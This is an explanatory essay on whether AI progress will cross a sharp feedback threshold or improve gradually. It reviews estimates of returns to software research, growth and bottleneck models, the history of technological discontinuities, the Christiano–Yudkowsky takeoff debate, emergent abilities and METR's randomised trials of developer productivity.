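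The second equation applies once AI does the research. Better software means more or better AI researchers on the same chips, so research accumulates at a rate proportional to S. With suitable units,

dR/dt = S

To double S, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of S therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last one, and a workforce that is twice as productive does that research. Dividing by two shows that each doubling takes

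2^((1 − r)/r)

times as long as the one before. At r = 1 this factor is exactly 1, and software keeps doubling at a steady pace. Above 1 the doublings get shorter and below 1 they get longer, so in this model the feedback threshold is r = 1.

Eth and Davidson assume for illustration that the first doubling takes a month. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. At r = 3, each takes 63% as long as the last, so the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Above r = 1, the times for an endless series of doublings add up to a finite total, so the equations imply infinite progress by a definite date. No real system would do that, and Eth and Davidson expect r to fall as software approaches the physical limits of what the chips can do, and progress to slow down once r is below 1.

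A "doubling" of software needs a definition, because a new ability is hard to compare with a saving in computing power. Eth and Davidson count any improvement as a doubling if it helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies would. This definition makes r the quantity the model needs, but it also makes r very hard to measure.

### The evidence on r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does any of the research, because human research on software should face the same growing difficulty. Eth and Davidson rely mostly on evidence from image recognition. Epoch AI found that the computing power needed to train an image recogniser to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. It approximated research effort by the number of people publishing on both computer vision and deep learning. Its middle estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4.

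Epoch AI's estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson give these estimates less weight, partly because some of the programs do not use deep learning.

Eth and Davidson then adjust their estimates of r upwards. The estimates leave out improvements that developers make after training, such as better prompts and tools, and counting them might double r. The estimates also leave out much of the value of new abilities, which might double r again. Their best guess before considering the limits of hardware is therefore "perhaps" 1 to 4.

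The largest problem with the estimates is that computing power was growing throughout the period. Researchers use it to run experiments, so some of the progress attributed to extra researchers may have come from extra chips. Suppose efficiency doubles every nine months and the number of researchers doubles every 12.6 months. If only researchers count, r is 12.6 ÷ 9 = 1.4. But if computing power for experiments doubles every six months and matters as much as researchers do, the combined input doubles about every 8.1 months, and r is only 8.1 ÷ 9 = 0.9.

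If the supply of chips stops growing, AI adds researchers but no experiments, so half of the research input stays fixed and the effective value drops to 0.45. But better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If that compute falls as fast as software improves, the value returns to 0.9. With the same historical data, the loop could therefore be well above the threshold, slightly below it or far below it, depending on assumptions about experiments.

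Eth and Davidson give several reasons to expect the smaller reduction. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could experiment at that scale. Small experiments can also help researchers learn about large systems, as when OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Automated researchers might also choose and design their experiments better. But Eth and Davidson concede that cheaper computing won't allow many more useful experiments if those experiments have to grow along with the best models.

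In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) give a range of 0.5 to 2 after allowing for this problem. They also cite another estimate, by Davidson and a co-author, of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They put the chance that the software loop alone would keep accelerating at about 50%, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles. This probability is a judgement, and the data could hardly support a more confident one, since both ranges extend well to either side of 1.

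*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a more critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the case rests on weak data and misspecified models. It finds the signs of increasing returns suggestive but highly uncertain, and recommends targeted experiments. One commenter doubts this approach too and would rather study what prevents AI from doing the real tasks involved, such as its inefficient use of data or its inability to keep learning. Even a perfect measurement of r would show only how strong the loop becomes once AI does all the research, not when that happens.

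### Just above and just below the threshold

If nobody can tell whether r is 0.95 or 1.05, it matters how much the two cases would differ. The table measures time in multiples of how long the first doubling of software takes, and assumes that r stays constant.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for the first three doublings | Time until the model runs away |
|---|---|---|---|
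| 0.95 | 1.04 | 3.11 | never |
| 1.05 | 0.97 | 2.90 | 31 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2.68 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 2.21 | 3.4 |

The first two rows lie on opposite sides of the threshold, but their first three doublings differ by only about 7% in total, which is too little for any current measurement to detect. For example, Epoch AI estimated that the training efficiency of language models doubles every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

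The two worlds eventually diverge. After 12 units of time, software has doubled about 10 times at r = 0.95 and 15 times at r = 1.05. After 24 units, it has doubled about 17 and 46 times. At r = 1.05, growth becomes infinite after about two and a half years if the first doubling takes a month, and after about 15 years if it takes six months. The closer r is to 1, the longer this takes, and at r = 1.01 it takes about 146 units.

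Even the figure of 31 units probably overstates the speed, because it assumes that r stays at 1.05 the whole time. After 46 doublings, software is about 70 trillion times better. If r drifts down by even a tenth along the way, the system falls back below the threshold and its growth never runs away. So barely crossing a feedback threshold does not by itself produce a sudden jump. The loop has to be well above the threshold, as at r = 2, where the whole process takes less than three and a half times as long as the first doubling.

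The length of the first doubling would be noticeable straight away. Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of AI software now doubles about every six months. Once AI can do the research, the chips that trained a system could run enough copies of it to do the work of perhaps millions of excellent researchers. Eth and Davidson speculate that efficiency would then double every month or two. This speed-up comes from the size of the new workforce and would happen on either side of the threshold. If r = 0.95 and the first doubling takes one month, efficiency would double about 10 times in the first year, compared with twice a year at the present pace.

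In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a follow-up to the paper with Eth, Davidson estimates about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. If the automated workforce is large enough to begin with, three years of progress could happen in one even if r is not above 1.

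### Why the crossing has no fixed level of capability

The model of Eth and Davidson begins when AI does all the research. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks when the loop becomes self-amplifying in a system that may still include people. His measure of capability rises as AI makes it cheaper to complete a fixed set of research tasks to a fixed standard. He then defines a reproduction number, by analogy with the number of people that each carrier of a disease infects:

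reproduction number = χa/σ

Here a is how much a small gain in capability would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way. χ, which he calls operational closure, is the share of that benefit that reaches the next system after testing, integration, training and deployment. σ is how much the same gain makes further progress harder. When the number calculated from these terms is above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next, and when it is below 1 they fade.

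Suppose a small gain could make later research 3% more productive, but also uses up easy discoveries, which makes research 1.5% less productive. If 40% of the benefit carries over to the next system, the reproduction number is 0.4 × 3 ÷ 1.5 = 0.8. If 60% carries over, it is 1.2. A company could go from 0.8 to 1.2 with the same model by testing and adopting AI-written code more efficiently. Another company with a better model could stay below 1 because its review process discards most of the model's output. The reproduction number therefore need not cross 1 at any particular level of capability. It can also cross 1 while people remain in the process, as long as they evaluate and integrate the results efficiently.

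The earlier model is the special case in which AI does all the research and none of the benefit is lost. Then a and χ both equal 1, σ equals 1/r, and the reproduction number is r. With partial losses, a loop with r = 1.2 is below the threshold if 80% of the benefit gets through (a reproduction number of 0.96) and above it if 90% does (1.08).

More money, chips or staff can speed up research without changing the reproduction number, because in Burtsev's basic model they speed up the feedback and the exhaustion of easy discoveries equally. Fast progress is therefore not evidence that a system has crossed the threshold. A system can also cross it before anyone sees research accelerate, because the rate at which an extra improvement amplifies itself is zero at the threshold and rises smoothly above it, and each round of feedback has to wait until the improvement is built into a new system.

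Suppose that ordinary progress makes research twice as hard every year and that an improvement takes six months to feed back into research. The extra lead from a small improvement then doubles about every 27 years at a reproduction number of 1.05, and about every 20 months at 2. Doing more research can shorten the doubling time at 1.05, but not to less than about seven years unless the company also shortens its six-month cycle.

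Burtsev also simulates complete trajectories. He puts today's capability at 0, AGI at 0.5, artificial superintelligence (ASI) at 0.8 and the limit of the current research paradigm at 1. In the simulations, research becomes harder as capability approaches the limit. Half of the potential benefit is realized at the start, and the share rises with capability. Without any feedback, AGI arrives after 24 years, a timescale he chose to match expert surveys.

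| Strength of feedback (a) | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

With a at 0.5, the reproduction number never reaches 1, yet ASI arrives 22 years earlier than without feedback. With a at 3, the number starts at 0.75, passes 1 at a capability of about 0.11, peaks at 1.06 and drops below 1 again at about 0.30, long before AGI. The much earlier dates depend far more on the total strength of the feedback than on this brief period above 1. If a is 2.8 instead of 3, the number peaks at 0.99, but solving Burtsev's equation without the six-month delay shows that AGI arrives only about half a year later and ASI about two years later.

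Burtsev writes that no direct measurements exist for the strength of the feedback, the share that gets through or the growing difficulty. He chose values that would produce different kinds of behaviour, so the years in the table are not forecasts. The model contributes a list of things to measure. It also shows that a small gain could still have a large effect if it raises several factors at once or one of them by a lot. If people stop checking an AI system's work once it is reliable enough, χ could quickly rise from 50% to 95%. A reproduction number of 0.9 would then become 1.7, without any change in how hard research is.

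Companies can also cross the threshold together. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and each improvement at one also leads to 0.4 improvements at the other. Each improvement then leads to 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 further improvements per cycle, so the pair is above the threshold although neither laboratory is by itself. A company that monitors only its own reproduction number could therefore miss the crossing. In Burtsev's scenarios, an open network of three developers gets from AGI to ASI in 2.8 years, while three closed laboratories take 6.1 years, even though he gives the open network 20% less research effort.

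### Feedback through chips and the wider economy

Advances in chip technology and chip production can also feed back into AI progress. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that r is around 4 for chip technology, even after adjusting for diminishing returns, and they think there is a 65% chance that this loop alone would keep accelerating. They put the chance at 80% for chip production by robots in automated factories. The values of r for different loops add up, so a software loop with r below 1 could still be part of a larger loop with r above 1. They estimate the chance of continued acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together and 90% for all three. Loops that include hardware are stronger but probably slower, since new chips and factories take longer to build than new software.

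*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to the whole economy. It uses a semi-endogenous growth model, in which ideas become harder to find and growth normally requires more and more research effort. The model has two feedback loops. In the first, progress in one research sector makes research in others more productive. Better chips, for instance, help software researchers run more experiments. In the second, higher output funds more research and computing power. Growth becomes explosive, meaning its rate keeps rising, when the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

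In the model, whether growth becomes explosive depends on labour's share of income, how fast returns diminish in each technology sector, and the share of tasks AI has automated in each sector. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, that automating just 13% of tasks in every sector, including the production of ordinary goods and services, would be enough. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring explosive growth closer as automating one in the production of final goods, because returns have diminished much more slowly in hardware.

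The growth rate also rises more steeply as automation nears the threshold. At 8% automation, the economy's long-run growth rate doubles, and at 13% growth becomes explosive. An economy close to the threshold should therefore already be growing unusually fast, which counts against the idea that it would get there without warning. But the warning could come late, because an economy can take a long time to reach its new long-run growth rate, and automation could pass 13% in the meantime.

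The 13% figure depends on the strong assumption that a large enough increase in automated tasks can always make up for slow growth in the rest, so the tasks that only people can do never become bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues say they consider such bottlenecks important. With bottlenecks, a growing supply of AI workers would add less and less to output, and the growth that AI had started would trail off. The paper finds that explosive growth remains possible if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to offset this. Whether the economy has crossed the threshold then depends on how fast the share of automated tasks is rising, as well as on its current level.

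The paper's most quoted result is a simulation in which output becomes infinite within six years. It assumes that AI has fully automated software research and 5% of the work in the other sectors, and it leaves out the bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues point out that when the feedback is only slightly stronger than the threshold requires, the same kind of growth may take many decades to run away. The six-year result applies to an economy far above the threshold. If automation instead rose from 12% to 14% and stayed there, the long-run outcome would be completely different, but little would change in the next few years.

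## The view that there is no sharp point

Gradualists think that each generation of AI systems does somewhat more than the last, and that the effects grow accordingly. They may well believe that AI will transform research, and some expect it soon, but they deny that one small improvement in one model will cause the transformation.

### How often technologies jump

Much of the historical evidence comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020). The researchers looked for technologies that seemed to have improved suddenly, chose a measure for each (cotton ginned per person per day, for example) and worked out how fast it had been improving. They then calculated how many years ahead of that trend each new record arrived. If a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, a new record of 800 represents 100 years of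 progress at the old rate. Since only five years have passed, the jump is 95 years.

Across 38 trends, they found 88 jumps of more than ten years of progress, which came from 63 events. Most of these jumps hardly stood out from a noisy or patchy record. Only ten events both broke clearly with the earlier trend and brought more than a century of progress at once. These included the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental ballistic missile.

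On average, a trend had about one chance in a thousand of such a jump in any given year, or about 2% over 20 years. That rate is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that might contain jumps. AI Impacts (2019) acknowledges that it had no formal procedure for choosing cases. An independent check, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author assumed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves four, and suspected that even four was too many.

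How often progress jumped depended heavily on what was measured. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that 16 measures of product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 measures averaged 0.7. The steamship Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it roughly 400 years ahead of the trend, but it never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years. Nuclear weapons were thousands of times as powerful as conventional explosives of the same weight, but AI Impacts could not establish that they delivered more explosive power for the money. Only three of the measures came close to measuring net value. None of those three jumped, but the sample is too small to support a firm conclusion.

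Some of the ten large jumps look like threshold effects. Aircraft got faster and flew further year after year, but none could cross the Atlantic non-stop until its range reached about 1,600 miles. When Alcock and Brown did so in 1919, they flew at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Airspeed had only one jump of more than ten years' progress between 1903 and 1976, in 1956. Smooth progress in aircraft therefore led to an abrupt change in how fast people could cross the ocean. The first intercontinental missile followed the same pattern, cutting the delivery time for a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace points out that someone who had followed the speed of rockets could plausibly have predicted this.

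AI Impacts' count also leaves out changes of pace, which would be the first sign of a feedback threshold. In a quick tally that she says needs checking, Grace found a sharp change of pace in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors was rising by 0.41 degrees a year before a jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it.

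The study's two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, contained no jump of ten years or more. AI Impacts has also considered arguments that AI might be an exception among technologies. It found none of them convincing, though it regards the question as open. One argument is that AI could improve itself. AI Impacts replies that feedback loops are common and very rarely run fast enough or far enough to dominate, so somebody has to show why this one would. Another argument is that a developer could make a huge number of copies of the first capable system at once. AI Impacts replies that this is true of all software, and that new copies normally replace copies of something slightly worse.

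These replies rest partly on jumps being rare, and AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years when it wrote them. Grace concluded from the later, larger count that jumps are more common than she had thought, though still not very common. The reply about feedback loops is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it gives little indication of what the evidence will show. Researchers have tried to find out by estimating r, the returns to software research, and so far their estimates fall on both sides of the threshold.

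### Why a slightly worse system should come first

The history gives a base rate but no mechanism, which Christiano (2018) supplied in *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that will already transform the world. Yudkowsky answers the essay passage by passage in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of an online discussion.

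Christiano calls the gradual path a "slow takeoff" and defines it as world output doubling over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be fast by ordinary standards, since doubling output in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, while at 3% growth it takes about 23 years. Christiano stresses that AI would have a larger effect on the world sooner in a slow takeoff, because systems built before superintelligence would already matter a great deal.

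His main reason is that investors would fund a weaker system as soon as it was profitable. If someone can raise a certain sum to train a system that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much six months earlier for a weaker system that could still transform it, because that investor would have collected six months of enormous profits. The same reasoning applies to the step before that, and a company that waits for the finished product loses business to a rival that sells a rough version sooner. Developers will also accept a slower or more expensive system to get a valuable ability early. The ability should therefore first appear in a weak form and then improve.

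Yudkowsky replies that having 95% of the technology often brings much less than 10% of the effect. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. He also doubts that rough versions of transformative AI would get to change the economy at all. He says people can already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the delay is bureaucratic, so a system that designs one in an hour changes little until some AI can get past the bureaucracy.

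Bitcoin and the Wright brothers' airplane were single inventions, whereas Christiano's claim is about a whole industry in which many developers sell systems of slightly different quality. Yudkowsky grants that whole industries sometimes make money on the way to their greatest achievement. Early aircraft could not cross the Atlantic but could fly between cities, so their makers had customers long before the first transatlantic flight in 1919. The vaccine example is harder to answer, because investors cannot profit from a rough version that nobody is allowed to use. AI systems may likewise improve a great deal while regulation holds back their effects.

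The two also disagree about feedback. Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky objects that a chain reaction with a multiplication factor of 0.999 behaves very differently from one with a factor of 1.001. But as with Fermi's pile, a difference that small takes many rounds to show. If a round of AI development takes months, mediocre self-improvers could exist for years before great ones appear. Yudkowsky suggests a gap of a month or even an hour, which would require much shorter rounds or a jump to a factor well above 1.

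### The part of the work that AI does not speed up

Bottlenecks are the other main reason to expect gradual effects. If AI makes a share a of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − a + a/s)

Even if s is unlimited, this factor cannot exceed 1/(1 − a). Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share takes no time | Overall speed-up if that share becomes 10 times faster |
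|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 5.3 |
| 95% | 20 | 6.9 |
| 99% | 100 | 9.2 |

Experiments could be the slow part of AI research. A team that spends 40% of its time waiting for training runs can become at most 2.5 times faster, even if AI does everything else instantly. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a 2026 Hyperdimensional essay, the policy writer Dean Ball adds that somebody has to decide who gets the computing power. If chips stay scarce, laboratories will keep settling this through bureaucracy and internal politics, which Ball expects to be much harder to automate than coding.

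Judgment could be another bottleneck. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that recent gains are mostly in tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, and that progress on those does not imply progress on the rest of research. He cites an experiment in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers. They handled the engineering but failed to change course when an approach was clearly not working. Ball's essay suggests that a researcher with good ideas could get around this by having many automated junior researchers test them. Humans would still supply the judgment, but each judgment would lead to many more experiments, until the computing power ran out.

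Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the bottleneck argument to the whole economy. They treat output as a combination of many tasks:

Y = (Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done and αᵢ is its weight. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how well more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it below 1, which makes the tasks "weak links", meaning that even an infinite amount of some tasks leaves total output finite. If σ is 0.5 and the weights add up to 1, the equation reduces to the bottleneck formula. Unlimited output on tasks with a combined weight of a then multiplies total output by 1/(1 − a), if the other tasks stay the same. Software has a weight of about 2%, so unlimited software output would raise total output by about 2%. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026) gives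 the same figure in a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti.

In the model, handing a task to a machine need not cause a jump in productivity. A firm switches from people to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing. The same is true of the researcher who starts delegating a task once AI succeeds 51% of the time. Productivity rises afterwards because machines improve faster than people, by at least 3 percentage points a year in the historical data. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their growth up to 2023 in total factor productivity, which is the growth in output that additional labour and capital do not explain.

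They then simulate two futures. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If it makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth keeps accelerating and incomes become infinite around 2060. Even in the second case the acceleration takes decades, and the explosion comes only when machines take over the last weak links.

These dates are very uncertain. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to identify which tasks had been automated and when, which they call a "heroic measurement", and they mark the paper as preliminary. Balsinde's summary of their talk six weeks earlier mentions a 75-year delay before explosive growth. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the gap between economists' and AI companies' forecasts largely to the weight that economists give to weak links. In *Weak links and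 limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor puts growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario at 13% in 2040, but expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come earlier. Even at 13%, output would double in less than six years, which is not far from Christiano's slow takeoff.

Growth can also be very fast for a while even if the total gain is limited. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, calls the bottleneck objection relatively weak for this reason. If AI takes over 95% of the work and the bottleneck formula holds, output can rise twentyfold before it reaches the limit. A twentyfold rise over 20 years would be growth of about 16% a year.

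Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that weak links may slow the benefits of AI while speeding up the risks, so the dangers need not be gradual even if the benefits are. Growth needs nearly all the links to improve, but an attacker may need to break only one. A system that is superhuman at software and mediocre at everything else would add little to output, yet someone could use it to hack the financial system.

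### Whether bottlenecks remove a threshold or only delay it

A defender of thresholds can use the same formula. If AI took over another ten percentage points of a research process each year and did its share instantly, research would be only twice as fast after five years but ten times as fast after nine. As the remaining human share then fell from 10% to 1%, the speed would rise from ten times to a hundred times the original. Bottlenecks would keep the effects small for years, and most of the gain would come at the end, so it is more plausible that a system could be near a threshold and still have had little effect.

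Gradualists can answer that the sharp ending depends on two unrealistic assumptions. The first is that AI does its share of the work instantly. If AI is instead ten times faster than people, raising its share from 90% to 99% raises the overall speed from 5.3 to 9.2 times the original, less than a doubling. The second is that the human share shrinks by the same amount every year until it is gone. The last tasks are probably the hardest, so AI may take them over more slowly. If the human share halves every year, from 50% to 25% to 12.5%, the maximum speed-up doubles every year, from 2 to 4 to 8, and research would become much faster without any one year standing out.

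AI also takes over the last tasks at different times in different places. Similarly, AI Impacts argues that machines don't overtake people at a single moment, because people differ in skill and a machine's advantage over them varies from task to task. Averaging then smooths out the individual jumps. Suppose AI goes abruptly from doubling the pace of research to raising it twentyfold in each of ten fields, one field per year. The average speed-up rises from 2 to 20 in ten equal steps, even though every field has a sharp threshold.

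This answer is more convincing for research in general than for AI research. Biologists and engineers work in thousands of institutions with different equipment and rules, whereas a handful of companies build the leading AI systems. If the last bottleneck at one of those companies is a rule that people must review every result, its managers could drop the rule across the whole company on the same day. Differences between tasks would still make the change somewhat more gradual, but differences between places would have little effect.

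However, a steep rise does not require a jump at any point. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes an earlier model by Tom Davidson, who also worked on the estimates of r. In this model, early AI systems speed up AI research a little, later ones more, and systems close to human level many times over. Later progress then takes far less time than a simple forecast would suggest, without any key insight or special model. A gradualist can accept all of this and still disagree with the threshold views about whether visible intermediate steps come before the steep part, and how long those steps last.

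### Faster progress that few people notice

Ball's essay describes a future in which the speed-up is real but hard to see from outside. Ball compares it to watching a Bugatti go past at 200 miles per hour and, a few minutes later, another at 300. The difference is huge for anyone inside the car, but to a bystander both are just extremely fast. AI already improves faster than most people can follow, so automated research could accelerate it dramatically while most of the public and most policymakers barely notice, especially at first. Ball expects that pundits would then dismiss the idea as hype.

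Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that individual laboratories make their use of computing power about four times as efficient each year, which Ball writes as 400%. Ball suggests that automated researchers might raise this to 480% or 800% if human researchers already find most of the practical improvements. With ten times as many researchers and plenty of undiscovered improvements, the figure might reach 4,000%, but he thinks this unlikely.

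Ball treats this as the pessimistic case for automated research. In his other scenario, automated research produces a new kind of AI, largely on its own, and everyone notices. He does not claim to know which is more likely.

The first scenario is gradual for the public, but the pace inside the laboratories could change abruptly, and AI research could pass a feedback threshold without any outward sign. The public may also experience a smooth technical improvement as a sudden change, as happened with digital cameras. So neither a lack of public excitement nor a burst of it is good evidence of what is happening in research.

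### What gradualists should expect to see

Christiano's definition gives the clearest prediction. If he is right, AI will make the world economy grow several times faster than it does now for some years before any system causes growth fast enough to double output in a year. Yudkowsky expects world output to stay on its trend until the world ends abruptly, so if he is right, the evidence will come too late for anyone to use. Ordinary growth today is not evidence for either view, because both men expect it while AI is still weak.

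Developers' own research offers earlier tests. If effects grow gradually, a model slightly behind the best one should be only slightly less useful to researchers, and a company that falls a few months behind should lose only a few months of progress. AI should speed up different teams at different times. Staff should end up spending more of their time on whatever AI does worst, such as choosing experiments or allocating computing power. Removing each bottleneck should bring a moderate gain and expose the next one.

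The threshold views allow a different pattern, in which several releases bring steady gains on tests but hardly change the speed of research, and then another release with an ordinary gain doubles that speed. Gradualists would have trouble explaining this unless something else changed at the same time, such as a large new data centre opening.

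## Whether small gains have had large effects

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers first looked for sudden gains in test scores, which were available long before AI systems were much help in research. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. One of its examples is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Models trained with up to about 10²² arithmetic operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better. Extrapolating from the smaller models' flat scores would not have predicted the rise. But the larger models had used at least thirty times as much computation, so the gain in scale was not small.

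*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) traced many of the jumps to the way tests are scored. Suppose a model has to get all five digits of a sum right, and its accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 80% to 95%. Its score then rises from 3% to 33% to 77%, because the accuracies for the five digits multiply. Long tasks magnify small gains in reliability for the same reason. GPT-3's arithmetic improved gradually when each answer was scored by how far it was from the correct one. On one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced "emergent" abilities in image models by scoring them more strictly.

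Wei and colleagues had raised this possibility themselves, and later work suggests that scoring explains much of the abruptness but not all of it. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. On several tests, scores stayed at chance level until the loss fell below about 2.2, whatever the size of the model, and this was also true with graded scoring. As the loss fell further, scores climbed steadily, without a jump. This pattern fits the idea that some effects begin only above a certain level of capability.

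Abrupt gains can also be partly predictable. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that weaker models start to show an ability if they are first trained on examples of the task. The team could sometimes use those models to predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

All-or-nothing scoring is still legitimate. In a 2023 blog post replying to the criticism, Wei argued that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Partial credit would be just as arbitrary for a mathematical proof with one false step, or a software update that crashes the program. Strict scoring is therefore better for judging the value of a model's work to someone who needs a finished result, although graded scoring is better for predicting when the model will succeed.

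Strict scoring can also understate how useful a model is. A researcher who can find and fix one wrong digit in a minute gets most of the benefit of a correct answer from a nearly correct one. Test scores alone therefore can't show whether an ability really emerges suddenly, because that depends partly on who uses the output and which errors they can fix.

### Software developers with and without AI

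Randomised trials measure the benefit more directly. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers to work on large open-source projects they already knew well. The developers listed 246 tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

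The developers in the trial were wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its size, even though they had just done the work. This is a reason for caution about most other evidence on uplift, which comes from asking people.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects contributed more than 800 tasks. The table gives the estimates METR (2026) published in February.

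| Developers | Change in time per task when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, second trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, second trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both intervals in the second trial include zero, so the trial does not establish that AI made either group faster. But some people announced that METR had found an 18% boost in productivity. Bowley (2026) warned against this reading in *METR's developer productivity research*.

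METR itself considers the data unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from it. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer said he avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

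A small number of missing tasks can hide a large effect. Suppose all tasks take equally long by hand, and AI halves the time for one in five and saves 4% on the rest. The true average saving is about 13%, but if developers keep all the tasks that AI halves out of the trial, the measured saving is only 4%.

There were also problems with the measurements. Developers sometimes worked on something else while an AI agent was busy, which made it hard to measure how long a task had taken. Some produced work of a different quality when they could use AI, and one completed none of the tasks for which METR had prohibited AI. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, and its *Progress Report* (2026) describes the data as suggesting "material acceleration". But METR also calls the data "only very weak evidence" for how much the speed-up had grown.

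### A crossing or a slope

If the effect did change sign, AI went from slowing these developers down to saving them time in less than a year. The numbers fit gradual improvement at least as well as a threshold.

For the returning developers, the ratio of task time with AI to task time without it fell from 1.19 to 0.82, a drop of 31%. If the two estimates are independent and their intervals are 95% intervals, the drop could be anywhere from about 5% to 50%. The evidence that AI had become more helpful is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence that it now saved time. Even this comparison is shaky, because the ten developers who returned may differ from the six who did not.

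The models had also improved a great deal between the trials. The blogger Dubach cites METR time horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models in the first trial, and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. The models available during most of the second trial were somewhere in between. If the horizon had risen the full distance, it would have doubled about 3.6 times, and each doubling would have made assisted work about 11% faster. With fewer doublings, the speedup per doubling would have been larger. Either way, a large rise in measured capability went with a moderate change in speed.

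Output doesn't jump when the effect passes zero, just as the researcher's output barely changed when delegation became worthwhile. Behaviour may have changed more abruptly. In early 2025, METR could find experienced developers willing to do half of their tasks without AI, and within a year many were refusing. Lower pay explains part of this, and people also grow attached to tools that don't help them much, as the first trial showed. But a usefulness threshold should produce this kind of sudden adoption.

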